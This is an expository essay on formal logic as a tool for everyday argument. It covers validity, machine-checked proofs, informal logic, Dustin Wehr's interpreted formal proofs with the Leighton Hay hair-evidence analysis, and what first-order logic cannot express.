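# Formal logic as a medium for everyday argument

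## Validity, first-order logic and everyday argument

Formal logic is the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. It uses artificial languages with an exact grammar, and it has been most successful in mathematics, where computers now check proofs too long for a person to read through. Some philosophers and computer scientists have also wanted to use it for ordinary arguments about policy, law and ethics. Leibniz hoped for something similar in the seventeenth century, and Dustin Wehr defended a detailed version in a 2015 thesis. Wehr uses first-order logic, the standard formal language of names, predicates and quantifiers ("for all", "there is").

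By an argument, logicians mean a set of premises that someone offers as reasons for a conclusion. (A quarrel between people is a dispute.) Suppose a resident writes to the local paper: "The city should close Mill Street to cars. It runs past a school, after all, and the city should close every street that runs past a school." The conclusion comes first here, as it often does in speech, and "after all" signals that reasons are on the way. In the usual order the argument runs:

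- The city should close to cars every street that runs past a school.
- Mill Street runs past a school.
- So the city should close Mill Street to cars.

### The argument in symbols

Writing this in first-order logic begins with a domain, the collection of things under discussion. Here it is the streets of the city. Next comes a key to the symbols:

- m: Mill Street
- S(x): x runs past a school
- C(x): the city should close x to cars

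The letter m is a name, and a name picks out exactly one thing in the domain. S and C are predicates, which become sentences when a name fills the gap that x marks, so that S(m) symbolizes "Mill Street runs past a school". The whole argument becomes:

- ∀x (S(x) → C(x))
- S(m)
- Therefore C(m)

The sign ∀ is the universal quantifier, "for all", and the arrow means "if … then". The top line reads "for every x, if x runs past a school, then the city should close x to cars". The arrow is the material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, and it matches the English "if" only roughly. The other logical symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" in the sense that allows both, ∃ for "there is", and = for identity. Many versions add function symbols for expressions such as "the length of x".

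*Building blocks of FOL*, a chapter of the Open Logic Project's textbook, gives this argument: Willard is a logician, and all logicians wear funny hats, so Willard wears a funny hat. In a simpler logic that uses one letter for each whole sentence, this becomes "P, Q, therefore R", and nothing connects R to P and Q. First-order logic keeps the connection because it represents the parts that the sentences share, such as "logician" and "funny hat".

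The sentence "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), has two readings, which are true under different conditions. Brackets distinguish them in a formula, which must be either (J ∧ M) ∨ K or J ∧ (M ∨ K). *Classical Logic* proves that the grammar of the formal language allows only one way of building each formula, so this sort of ambiguity cannot arise there. Anyone who symbolizes the sentence therefore has to choose a reading.

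### Valid and sound

The name m refers to a street only under an interpretation. An interpretation consists of a domain with at least one thing in it, an assignment of one thing in the domain to each name, and, for each predicate, a list of the things it is true of, called its extension. Given an interpretation, every sentence of the language is either true or false.

An argument is valid if its conclusion is true under every interpretation that makes all its premises true. The Mill Street argument is valid by this definition. Under any interpretation that makes both premises true, whether or not it is about streets and schools, m names something in the extension of S, and everything in the extension of S is also in the extension of C, so C(m) is true.

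Now suppose a neighbour puts the case a little differently: "The only streets the city should close are ones that run past a school. Mill Street runs past a school. So the city should close it." At the speed of conversation this sounds like the same argument. In symbols the arrow has turned around:

- ∀x (C(x) → S(x))
- S(m)
- Therefore C(m)

To show that an argument is invalid, it is enough to find one interpretation that makes the premises true and the conclusion false, a counterexample interpretation. The Open Logic Project's chapter *Using interpretations* advises keeping the domain small, and two streets will do:

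- Domain: Mill Street and Church Lane
- m: Mill Street
- S is true of both streets
- C is true of Church Lane only

The general premise is true because every street in C is also in S. S(m) is also true, but C(m) is false. The interpretation need not concern streets. If the domain is animals, S(x) means "x is a mammal", C(x) means "x is a dog", and m is a particular whale, then the neighbour's reasoning becomes "every dog is a mammal, this whale is a mammal, so this whale is a dog".

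Changing the order of quantifiers is a similar mistake, and people may not notice it in an argument such as "Every resident hates the traffic on some street, so there is some street whose traffic every resident hates." With R(x) for "x is a resident", T(y) for "y is a street" and H(x,y) for "x hates the traffic on y", the premise is ∀x (R(x) → ∃y (T(y) ∧ H(x,y))) and the conclusion is ∃y (T(y) ∧ ∀x (R(x) → H(x,y))). If there are two residents and each hates the traffic on just one street, but not the same street, the premise is true and the conclusion is false. The symbols are useful here because the two English sentences use nearly the same words, while the formulas plainly differ in structure.

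Validity depends on the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have false premises. Suppose the school on Mill Street shut last summer and the letter-writer missed the news. The original argument is still valid, but one of its premises is now false, so it gives no support to its conclusion. The conclusion might still be true for another reason, such as the street being too narrow for cars. A valid argument with true premises is called sound. The Open Logic Project's chapter *The scope of logic* gives an example that is valid but not sound: oranges are either fruit or musical instruments, oranges are not fruit, so oranges are musical instruments. An argument can also be invalid even if its premises and conclusion are all true, as in "London is in England, Beijing is in China, so Paris is in France."

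One can rebut an argument by showing that it is invalid or that a premise is false, and as the chapter points out, logic helps only with the first. Most people who want to keep Mill Street open would challenge the general premise rather than validity, arguing that the city should not close a street past a school if ambulances have no other way to the hospital.

### Proofs, and why a machine can check them

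The definition of validity mentions every interpretation, and there are infinitely many of them. The Open Logic Project's chapter *Reasoning about interpretations* draws the obvious consequence: a thousand interpretations in which a formula comes out true do not show that it always does. Proofs get around the difficulty. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. For Mill Street, four lines suffice:

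1. ∀x (S(x) → C(x)), a premise
2. S(m), a premise
3. S(m) → C(m), from line 1
4. C(m), from lines 2 and 3

The step to line 3 uses a rule for "for all", which lets one drop the quantifier from a formula that begins with ∀x and put the same name in every place that x held. The step to line 4 uses modus ponens, which lets one add B as a new line once A → B and A are both on the list.

Both rules concern only the shapes of formulas. To check line 4, a program looks for an earlier line made of some formula, an arrow and C(m), then looks for that first formula on a line of its own. It can do this without any information about streets or what a city should do. The check is useful because logicians have proved that the rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. They have also proved that every valid argument in first-order logic has a proof, so an argument has a proof exactly when it is valid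 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Finding a proof is harder than checking one. Most programs that search for proofs automatically are based on first-order logic, according to *Mechanical Mathematicians*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*. However, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every first-order argument, whether it is valid.

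Mathematicians now rely on machine checking at a scale that was hard to imagine a few years ago. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the fundamental rules of logic, which generally takes so many steps that a computer has to do it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a proof language whose logic is richer than first-order logic. Every Lean proof has to pass a small trusted program, the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026) explains that Lean's developers also recommend running several independent checkers, because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. Within a day, Alpöge's proof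 had passed the kernel and several of these checkers.

The checkers did only part of the work, however. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof against four criteria from the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The first criterion is that the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. As support, they cite the experts in Lean and number theory who had vetted the statement, which belongs to Mathlib, the library on which the proof builds. A checker can establish that a formula has a proof, but someone who understands both the formula and Riemann's hypothesis has to judge whether they mean the same thing. The four-line proof about Mill Street needs the same kind of judgment, and nobody maintains a library of vetted definitions for "the city should close x to cars".

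### Informal logic

Many philosophers who taught reasoning came to doubt that formal logic helped much with the arguments their students actually met, and informal logic grew out of that doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes it as the study of reasoning and inference in public debate, education, law, medicine and other real-life settings. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle introduced the term in *Dilemmas* (1954), suggesting that philosophy needed a logic for arguments more varied and less strict than those formal logic can handle.

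The bigger push came from teaching. In the 1960s, during the protests against the Vietnam War, North American students wanted courses that dealt with the issues of the day, and logic courses influenced by mathematical logic seemed remote from those issues. Howard Kahane's 1971 textbook drew its examples from newspapers, advertisements and political campaigns. Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, at the University of Windsor in Ontario, then turned a teaching reform into a field of research with a 1977 textbook, an international symposium, and a newsletter that grew into the journal *Informal Logic*. Johnson later said that one motive was a "dissatisfaction with formal logic as the vehicle for teaching skill in argument evaluation". Another was the wish for a complete theory of reasoning that went beyond formal deductive and inductive logic.

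Informal logicians kept much of the formal picture. They also take an argument to have premises, a conclusion and an inference between them, and they want the premises to be true, or at least acceptable, and the conclusion to follow. But they work on arguments in everyday language, and many of them ask for less than validity, because an invalid argument can still be good. The Open Logic Project gives this example: it has snowed in Calgary every winter so far, so it will snow there this winter. The argument is invalid, since a dry winter remains possible. The neighbour's muddled argument about Mill Street is also invalid, so someone deciding which arguments to believe needs more than validity to tell the two apart.

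Not everyone in the field gave up on formal methods. Howard Pospesel's textbooks applied formal logic to real-life cases, while other authors did not use it, following Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958).

### From sentence to formula

How much to expect of formal logic in everyday argument depends partly on how a formula relates to the sentence it stands for, and philosophers disagree about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches several positions. For Richard Montague and Donald Davidson, English sentences have an underlying logical form, and the right formula displays it. Leibniz and Gottlob Frege thought, at least in part, that ordinary language is too vague and ambiguous for serious reasoning and that a formal language should replace it. On that view, a formula is meant to leave out some of the original. Stewart Shapiro and others compare a formal language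 to Bohr's model of the atom, which brings out some features of its object and ignores or simplifies the rest. Shapiro's comparison seems the safest for everyday arguments because it doesn't require a formula to be faithful in every respect, though one still has to check in each case whether the omitted features mattered.

Putting an English sentence into first-order logic always leaves out some of its features, because the only thing that counts about a predicate is which things it is true of. If Richard Zach is the one person who teaches Logic III in Calgary, then "is Richard Zach" and "teaches Logic III in Calgary" have the same extension, and first-order logic does not distinguish between them. For this reason, the Open Logic Project's chapter *Extensionality* says that symbolizing an English sentence is not translating it, if a translation has to preserve meaning.

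What is lost in symbolizing an argument can change whether it counts as valid. "Every fox is cute, so all vixens are cute" is a good inference, since a vixen is a female fox. Put F for "fox", V for "vixen" and C for "cute", and the argument becomes invalid, because an interpretation can make V true of things that are not F. The Open Logic Project concludes that anyone who wants to move from an invalid formula to an invalid English argument must first argue that the symbolization lost nothing important.

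A valid formula needs the same care. In the Mill Street proof, C stood for "the city should close x to cars", and the proof works whether that means all day or only during the school run, with or without an exception for ambulances. The resident may have meant one of these, and the neighbours who object may be thinking of another. So when a machine finds the formal version of an everyday argument valid, it is unclear how much of the original argument it has checked.

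## The proposal to write arguments as machine-checked proofs

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a method, which he called a characteristic, that would make each step of reasoning about ethics and metaphysics as clear and certain as arithmetic. In "On the General Characteristic" (1679), he described how disputes usually went without one. The opponent responds to an argument by asking how anyone could know that its reasoning is truer than his own, instead of examining it. A proper examination would take weeks, the listeners lose patience, and "the emotions usually win out instead of reason".

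By 1706 Leibniz was more cautious. He wrote to Sophia of Hanover that with a method of reasoning by calculation, people could always say "let us calculate", even about probabilities, but they could get only as far as the data allowed. He doubted that he would ever carry out the project. He thought it needed more than one person, and that mankind was perhaps not mature enough to benefit from it.

Leibniz also lacked a logic of quantifiers, which the logical positivists had. They were philosophers of the early and middle twentieth century who wanted philosophy to be as exact as science, and historians generally agree that they failed. Wehr (2015), in *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues*, replies that they hardly attempted Leibniz's project, and so did not fail at it. Most of them thought that moral language does not report facts, so they formalized science instead.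 Hans Reichenbach, for example, wrote axioms for the theory of relativity, a subject in which Wehr sees little need for protection against rhetoric. Wehr thinks the few who did take on specific problems outside mathematics cared too much about elegant, general theories. His own rule is to fix a yes/no question before writing any formulas, and then to build only as much theory as that question requires. His account of the positivists suits his case, since it implies that nobody has yet tested the idea fairly.

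### Two later discussions

FRDCSA's *ReasonBase* proposes a growing public collection of machine-checked everyday arguments. The program CELT would translate English into logic, the OpenCyc project would supply ready-made axioms about the world, and the theorem prover Vampire would search for proofs. Users could adopt any axioms they liked, as long as the set was not provably inconsistent. FRDCSA concludes that disputes would then end.

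Checking proofs by machine would not necessarily settle a disagreement, because two positions can each be consistent and still conflict. One resident may hold that the city should close every street that runs past a school, and another that it should never close a street that ambulances need. If Mill Street runs past a school and ambulances need it, the two residents still disagree about whether to close it, though formalizing their positions may help them see why. The proposal also treats most of the work as already done, but it contains no formalized argument.

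In 2009, members of an online forum discussed whether formalization could be a general technique for thinking clearly. Some had found that it sharpened their ideas, while others doubted that it would be worth the effort. One wrote that formalizing a stranger's casual argument might take ten times as much work as the stranger had put into it, and that the stranger might then reply that the formal version had missed the point. Another thought that a formalization is of little use if it treats large chunks of an argument as single units, and very hard to produce if it represents every part. Another concern was that experts could demand a formal version to silence amateurs, who would not know how to begin.

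The discussion included a small test of the technique, an equation that calculated the probability that a two-part argument is wrong by multiplying the probabilities that each part is wrong. A critic objected that an argument fails if either part fails. Someone else replied that this is true of a chain of steps, but the equation was for two independent reasons for the same conclusion, which both have to fail. The equation exposed an ambiguity within a few lines, which counts in favour of formalizing. But nobody could tell whether the equation was right until someone explained in words what it was about.

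### The format

Wehr built his format around that need for explanation. An interpreted formal proof is a first-order proof that comes with a written guide to the intended meaning of its symbols. The key to the Mill Street argument was a guide of this kind, and Wehr says that most teachers of logic have used something similar. His entries are longer, though, typically between a sentence and a long paragraph. For C(x), "the city should close x to cars", the resident might write:

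"The council ought, all things considered, to keep private cars off x between eight and nine on school mornings. Buses, ambulances and residents' cars may still use it."

This entry answers some of the questions that the bare formula left open, and Wehr doesn't require it to answer them all. Wehr (2014), in *Challenges and examples of rigorous deductive reasoning about socially-relevant issues*, called an earlier version of the format a "vaguely-interpreted formal proof". In his view, a vague word has many acceptable interpretations, and readers can use the guide to see roughly which ones to consider. In a valid argument, any interpretation that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true, so the author can leave borderline cases open. For example, nobody has to decide how near the school gate a street must run unless the truth of some premise depends on it.

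Wehr divides the domain into sorts, such as people, dates and streets, and each predicate applies only to things of particular sorts. This is slightly more convenient for the author, who doesn't have to explain what a predicate such as "runs past a school" would mean for a date.

The author then labels each symbol as vague, mathematical or defined. Vague and mathematical symbols need an entry in the guide, while an entry for a defined symbol is optional. The formulas that serve as premises also get labels, and Wehr calls all of them axioms, however disputable they are. Suppose that the resident expands the letter into a longer argument with some figures about pupils. It could contain all four of Wehr's kinds of axiom:

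- An assumption significantly limits what the vague symbols can mean. "The city should close every street that runs past a school" is one, and most of the controversy will be about axioms like it.
- A simplifying assumption is an assumption that the author knows to be inaccurate, but uses to save time and believes does not bias the result. The resident might assume that every pupil arrives between eight and nine.
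- A claim places no significant limit on the vague symbols. The author is saying that it would be provable from uncontroversial axioms, as with "if 240 pupils come to school and three quarters of them walk, then 180 walk".
- A definition fixes the meaning of a new symbol entirely in terms of earlier ones. The resident could define a crowded street as one on which more than 100 pupils walk to school.

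The goal is another formula, here C(m), which must be provable from the axioms. The author may add an English version of each axiom for readers who find formulas difficult.

Wehr advises against trying to derive a vague subject from as few basic notions as possible, the way mathematicians often do with their subjects. An author may instead use many undefined symbols and axioms, and an assertion can stay an axiom until somebody demands a proof of it. Wehr believes this is the only way to reason faithfully about vague concepts.

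### Five ways to object

A reader either accepts the whole proof or criticizes it in one of five ways. A theorem prover can check that the goal follows from the axioms, so every objection has to concern what the symbols mean or whether the axioms are true.

In a semantic criticism, the reader names an axiom and a vague symbol in it, and says that the guide is too unclear for them to judge the axiom. This amounts to asking "What do you mean by that?" A neighbour might be unable to judge the general premise about school streets because the guide never mentions delivery vans. If talking to the author does not help, the neighbour can write a formula and ask whether it could be true under the intended meaning. The author then has a definite question to answer, which makes evasion harder.

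In a classification criticism, the reader objects that the author has treated a vague symbol as exact. Suppose the resident had labelled "runs past a school" as mathematical, as if no two people could disagree about it. A neighbour could point to Church Lane, which touches only the back fence of the playing field.

In a mathematical detail criticism, the critic asks the author to prove a claim from simpler ones. For example, the neighbour might want to see how the figure of 180 walking pupils was calculated.

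A subjective criticism rejects an assumption or a simplifying assumption, and Wehr distinguishes two strengths of rejection. Readers strongly reject an assumption if they find it false under every interpretation they consider acceptable, and weakly reject it if they find it false under some of those interpretations and true under others. For example, the neighbour may think the general premise is true if "close" means a ban for one hour and false if it means a ban all day. If the guide allows both readings, the neighbour should reject the premise weakly. Readers are supposed to take assumptions literally and criticize even flaws that the author could easily repair. The author can then add a condition or relabel the axiom as a simplifying assumption.

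Finally, a translation criticism is an objection that the English text attached to an axiom is misleading. Wehr added these texts late and somewhat reluctantly. He expected readers to rely on them whatever he told them, since English is easier to read than formulas, and a reader who does so may accept something the formula doesn't state.

A proof of this kind should ideally be locally refutable, which means that nobody in its intended audience needs to make a semantic or classification criticism. Each reader can then consult the guide and accept or reject each axiom without thinking about the others. Wehr says that most mathematical arguments in economics and game theory fall well short of this, as does every sophisticated abuse of statistics, because a critic has no definite place to start.

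Local refutability is a demanding standard, and it is relative to an audience the author chooses. In his argument that Canada should legalize assisted suicide, for instance, Wehr sets aside some religious readers. The standard also concerns only how easily people can judge the axioms, so a proof can meet it even if every reader rejects the same axiom. Wehr would count that as a partial success, since the author would know which axiom to defend.

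Wehr took the idea of having one author and many critics from Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's work on dialogue in informal logic. He was surprised to find that this field was the closest to his own project.

### Logic as regulation

Most arguments do not justify the work of writing a machine-checked proof. Wehr recommends the format for contentious questions that people have ample time to work on, which come mainly from public policy and law. When time is short, finished rough reasoning is probably better than an unfinished proof. When a question is not contentious, people have little motive for trickery, so a proof protects against less but takes just as much work to write. Leibniz made a similar point in a letter of 1678, writing that geometers can relax their rigour because they easily avoid errors, whereas errors are very easy to make in metaphysics and ethics.

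Wehr adds that a subject must not involve too much uncertainty, unless one side has the burden of proof. A criminal conviction can therefore be a good subject, because the prosecution has to prove its case and a convicted person may have decades to show that it did not.

He calls the role of formal logic "regulatory, and nothing more than that". Essays and blog posts are easier to write than proofs, and he concedes that they are more persuasive, but their lax standards help bad arguments at least as much as good ones. Formal deduction, he writes, is "our best tool for forcing the weaknesses of arguments to be exposed". It cannot make two people with different values agree on ethics, though it may help them find the fundamental disagreement behind their dispute over a complicated question.

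His best illustration is an argument he could not complete as he wished. Wehr wanted to prove that Canada should lift its lifetime ban on blood donations from men who had had sex with men, and add safeguards. Blood services rely on laboratory tests, but also on donors being honest about infections and risks. Wehr found no way to derive his conclusion without an assumption close to "lifting the ban will not lead many more people to lie". He could have passed over that question in an essay, and readers might not have noticed, but he had to answer it to complete the proof.

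Wehr reports that this happened repeatedly. He says that by formalizing arguments he found omissions he had missed in years of thinking and talking about an issue, and that he came to respect his opponents on every subject he tried. This is one enthusiast's account of his own experience, and he does not compare himself with people who spent as long on a careful essay. He says the project depends on the benefit of regulation outweighing the effort of formalizing.

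### Why not a richer logic?

Philosophers have developed many logics to represent features of ordinary reasoning that first-order logic leaves out. Wehr thinks his purpose requires at least first-order logic, but nothing much more complex. His main reason is that critics have to compare each axiom with its intended meaning, so the rules that connect formulas to meanings should be as simple as possible. In first-order logic, those rules involve little more than a domain and the extensions of the predicates.

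A richer logic might have a special symbol for "necessarily" or "it is known that". Its formulas can look simple while their meaning is obscure, and then the critic has to uncover the complexity. Wehr would rather the author did this, by expressing the extra notion through ordinary predicates and axioms, each open to criticism. He shows how to do so for modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. He gives the same answer to people who complain that the material conditional is a poor match for "if". An author who means that one thing causes another, or makes it more probable, should state a theory of causation or probability in first-order axioms and not expect the conditional to convey it.

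He also refuses to use logics of defeasible inference, in which a reasonable step may fail when new information arrives, because he believes deductive logic can handle the usual cases, including appeals to expert opinion. Putting an argument into deductive form makes it less persuasive, he says, but a bad argument loses more than a good one. If authors could use defeasible steps, he argues, few would do the extra work of making those steps valid. This is plausible, though he has no data on it. He also objects that arguing in a defeasible logic is not very different from arguing in ordinary language, so allowing it would remove the project's novelty. That gives a doctoral candidate a reason to avoid such logics, but it is a weak reason for anyone who simply wants better arguments.

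Wehr says that his case for first-order logic is neither rigorous nor deductive. It draws partly on his experience with a more convenient logic, which he dropped because it would have been another hurdle for newcomers and because converting it for the theorem provers slowed them down drastically. In the 2014 paper, he had been more tentative, allowing that another logic's concise notation might prove worth adopting after much more experience.

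### The hair in the newspaper

One of the longer examples in Wehr's thesis concerns a murder in an Ontario nightclub in 2002. Two men, Gary Eunich and Leighton Hay, were convicted. The case against Hay relied heavily on one witness, who picked an old picture of him out of a photo lineup and said she was 80% sure. She had described the killer as having two-inch dreadlocks. Hay's hair was short when police arrested him the next morning, so they proposed that he had cut it overnight. Their evidence was a balled-up newspaper with hair clippings in it, found at the top of his bathroom rubbish. Hay said the clippings came from an earlier beard trim.

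Later forensic tests showed that most of the clippings were very probably beard hairs. The prosecution then changed its theory, suggesting that Hay had trimmed both his beard and his scalp over the newspaper and emptied most of the hair into the toilet. Wehr finds the change suspicious but tests the new theory on its merits. The evidence is the widths of 89 hairs from the newspaper, which he compares with 90 hairs that experts took from Hay's scalp in 2010.

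| Maximum width (micrometres) | Hairs from the newspaper | Hairs from Hay's scalp |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 112.5 | 10 | 89 |
| 112.5 to 137.5 | 20 | 1 |
| 137.5 to 162.5 | 40 | 0 |
| 162.5 to 187.5 | 19 | 0 |

Wehr asks how probable the newspaper measurements are if Hay is guilty, and how probable they are if he is innocent. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio. The hairs count against Hay if this ratio is above 1, but not otherwise. The proof's goal is to show that the newspaper hair evidence is "neutral or exculpatory", and one of its assumptions connects the ratio to that goal.

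Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the chances that a hair from Hay's beard falls into each of the four width bands, from thinnest to thickest. If Hay is innocent, all the clippings are beard hairs, and the probability of the measurements is:

p₁¹⁰ × p₂²⁰ × p₃⁴⁰ × p₄¹⁹

If he is guilty, some of the clippings come from his scalp. Let α be the chance that a hair in the newspaper came from the beard. Scalp hairs fall into the thinnest band 89 times out of 90 and into the next band once, so the probability becomes:

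(αp₁ + (1−α)·89/90)¹⁰ × (αp₂ + (1−α)·1/90)²⁰ × (αp₃)⁴⁰ × (αp₄)¹⁹

Scalp hair in the mixture helps explain the ten thinnest hairs, but it makes the 59 hairs in the two thickest bands less probable. The prosecution's theory therefore does well only if α is high.

Nobody knows the true values of p₁ to p₄, because experts advised against sampling Hay's beard years later, when it would have grown thicker. Wehr averages over all single-peaked distributions in which the thinnest band is no more likely than any other. For the guilty case he also averages over a range of values of α, since neither side knew how Hay would have held or emptied the newspaper. His main result is that the ratio is below 1 whenever that range starts at 0.849 or lower. To make the hairs count against Hay, the prosecution would have to assume in advance that more than about 85% of the hair left in the newspaper came from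 his beard, even though he had just trimmed his whole scalp too.

In a second version of the result, Wehr assumes that the trim produced at most four beard clippings for every eleven from the scalp. The ratio is then below 1 as long as the prosecution's range includes a case in which a beard clipping was no more than 15 times as likely as a scalp clipping to end up in the newspaper. The four-to-eleven figure comes from hair counts that he admits he found only in untrustworthy sources. Even so, the prosecution cannot gain much by disputing the numbers within this framework, because by Wehr's calculations the ratio never rises above about 1.27. It reaches that value only if the prosecution fixes α at around 0.935, the value that best fits the measurements it is supposed to predict.

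Wehr then criticizes his own proof. The prosecution could object that his assumption about beard hair slightly favours the defence, or that it rules out hairs thicker than 187.5 micrometres. He answers both objections by adding a fifth band, which lowers the thresholds from 0.849 to 0.835 and from 15 to 13.9, and the conclusion still holds. Other doubts remain, such as whether Hay's scalp hair thinned between 2002 and 2010. Wehr would also have liked a proof that covered a whole family of reasonable assumptions about both kinds of hair. He challenges anyone to prove the opposite conclusion from assumptions that are as easy to accept as his, though he does not claim that his are easy to accept in absolute terms.

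The main result also depends on Claim 12, which the thesis does not prove. The claim is that the ratio is below 0.997 when α ranges from 0.849 to 1, and that starting the range lower only makes the ratio smaller. Wehr checked the number with software that gives no error bounds, and the rest by looking at graphs. He thought an expert could prove the claim quickly, but saw no point in asking one until a critic demanded a proof. According to a note in the thesis, he finished a complete proof after graduating.

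The Hay argument in the thesis is therefore not a machine-checked proof. Wehr wrote it in ordinary mathematical prose, with less detail than his own definition requires. A theorem prover did verify some of his other arguments, including one about Sue Rodriguez, whose case on assisted suicide reached the Supreme Court of Canada in 1993. The Hay example is still useful because it shows how deductive logic can deal with uncertain evidence. Its conclusion about probabilities follows strictly from assumptions about probabilities, which a critic can challenge one by one.

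In November 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously granted Hay a new trial based on the new hair analysis, the same measurements that Wehr used. A year later the Crown dropped the murder charge, and Hay went free.

### Tedium, and the system that was to relieve it

Wehr's view of the difficulties changed as he worked. In his March 2014 thesis proposal, *Predicate Logic for Rigorous Deductive Argumentation on Subjective and Vague Questions*, Wehr (2014) thought the only major impediment was the ordinary difficulty of solving problems, and he hoped the tedium would be temporary. Three months later he listed tedium as a main impediment and the one he found hardest to cope with. By the end of the thesis, he believed only one significant obstacle kept the project from attracting wider interest, which was that interpreted formal proofs are hard to write and hard to read. He says his own were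 tedious both to write and to read.

His remedy was better software. He had already published several proofs as web pages where readers could collapse sections, point at a symbol to see its meaning, and leave comments. He planned a website where several people could edit a proof together. Someone who knew logic would have to start each argument, but others could improve the guide and make criticisms. For every axiom, the site would record whether a critic accepted it, rejected it weakly or strongly, or found it too unclear to judge.

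Wehr first wanted strict rules of dialogue that would guarantee progress, but he chose a simpler plan because the rules were too complicated and too demanding for people who already had a proof to write. The simpler plan did not solve the problem that when an author rewords an entry in the guide, earlier criticisms may no longer mean the same thing. In the proposal, Wehr was not sure that connecting the system to a theorem prover would bring anything "besides satisfaction". He connected them anyway, and the provers verified most of the examples he put online.

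After graduating, Wehr co-founded a non-profit, Logic for Progress, to continue the work. For it he built a central part of the planned system, Structure Together, an editor that lets several people work on a structured document at once. According to his later résumé, the editor never got the polish or publicity it deserved, and it depended on a Google service that has since closed. The only use he records is a paid data-processing job for an oil refinery in 2017. He mentions no public dispute conducted with the editor in his résumés or on his home page.

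Wehr moved in 2017 to Legalese, a company that develops formal languages for contracts. He described that field as less subjective and better funded. He wrote of the status of Logic for Progress, "I suspect the world is not ready for this yet." A 2023 copy of his résumé still lists the organization as current, but on his home page he puts the thesis under "older researchy stuff" and promises to answer anyone interested in it.

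## Translating sentences into formulas

An author who adopts Wehr's format has to find a formula for every premise before a theorem prover can process the argument. A few ordinary sentences have no first-order formula unless the author adds objects such as sets to the domain. Many more have a formula that is clumsy, or that fits the sentence in one context and distorts it in another, and skill helps only with these.

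### "Most"

Suppose the letter-writer adds that most residents are in favour of closing Mill Street. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) gives the usual definition: most As are Bs if the As that are B outnumber the As that are not. Let the domain be the residents, and let F(x) be "x is in favour". First-order logic can express "at least two are in favour" as ∃x∃y(F(x) ∧ F(y) ∧ ¬x = y), and each further supporter requires one more quantifier. So if a council has nine members, "most councillors are in favour" can be translated as "at least five are in favour". This method doesn't work when the group's size is unknown, or when the premise has to hold for groups of any size.

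To prove that no formula does this job, choose a number n and compare two groups:

- Group A has 2n people, with n in favour and n against.
- Group B has 2n + 1 people, with n + 1 in favour and n against.

"Most are in favour" is false of group A and true of group B, but no formula with at most n nested quantifiers is true of one group and false of the other. Lecturers at the University of Cambridge (2010) define quantifier rank as the depth of nesting, so ∃x∃y(…) has rank 2, while ∃xF(x) ∧ ∃x¬F(x) has rank 1 because neither quantifier is inside the other.

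In each round of an n-round game, a challenger picks a person from either group, and a responder must pick someone from the other group who holds the same opinion. If the challenger returns to someone from an earlier round, the responder must return to that person's partner. Otherwise the responder must pick someone new. The responder can do this for all n rounds because each group has at least n people in favour and at least n against. Before the last round the players have used at most n − 1 people from each group, so someone suitable is always left.

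A formula with no quantifiers that is about people the players have already chosen can only combine statements of the form "this person is in favour" and "these two are the same person", so it has the same truth value for the matching people in the other group. If a formula begins with ∃x and is true in A, then some person in A makes the rest of the formula true. The responder has a match for that person in B, and the rest of the formula has one fewer level of quantifiers, so by the same reasoning it is true of the match. The same argument works from B to A, and ∀x needs no separate treatment because it is equivalent to ¬∃x¬. We can repeat this argument one level at a time, so every formula of depth n or less has the same truth value in both groups.

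Any formula proposed for "most" must be finite, so it has some depth n. It therefore fails to distinguish the structures A and B chosen for that n.

A comparison with simple machines helps explain why first-order logic cannot define "most". To check that all the residents on a list are in favour, a machine only has to detect any opponent. To check that at least five are in favour, it can count to five and stop. For "most", it needs a running tally with no upper limit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Johan van Benthem showed that the quantifiers first-order logic can define correspond to machines that have a fixed number of states and never return to a state they have left.

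Some everyday expressions can't be translated into first-order logic. "The villages are linked to each other by bus" is true if a passenger can get from any village to any other, changing buses if necessary. First-order logic can express "with at most three changes", but not "with some number of changes". This use of "each other" has no first-order definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Generalized Quantifiers*.

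One could add "most" to the logic as a third quantifier. Westerståhl, in *Quantifiers*, considers "most" perhaps the most convincing rebuttal of the old idea that first-order logic suffices for natural language, but he also points out that adding it makes the logic incomplete, meaning that no system of rules can prove all of its valid arguments and nothing else. A theorem prover could then search forever for a proof that doesn't exist, even though the argument is valid.

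### Critics who admire only one another

"Some critics admire only one another," known as the Geach-Kaplan sentence, cannot be translated into first-order logic. It is true if there is a group of critics none of whom admire themselves or anyone outside the group. The group can be of any size, but first-order quantifiers range over individuals, not groups. "Some councillors listen only to one another" has the same form and could easily come up in an argument about local government.

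The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Plural Quantification* outlines David Kaplan's proof, which reinterprets the sentence as a claim about numbers. Everything in the domain is assumed to be a critic, and "u admires v" means "u is 0, or u is v + 1". Then 0 admires everything, including itself, so it cannot belong to the group. Every other number admires only the number just below it, so if a number belongs to the group, the one below it must belong too.

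The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on contain no such group, because counting down from any member eventually reaches 0. But the first-order truths of arithmetic are also true under some unintended interpretations, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. Counting down from an extra number never reaches 0, so the extra numbers form such a group. The reinterpreted sentence is therefore true exactly when there are extra numbers.

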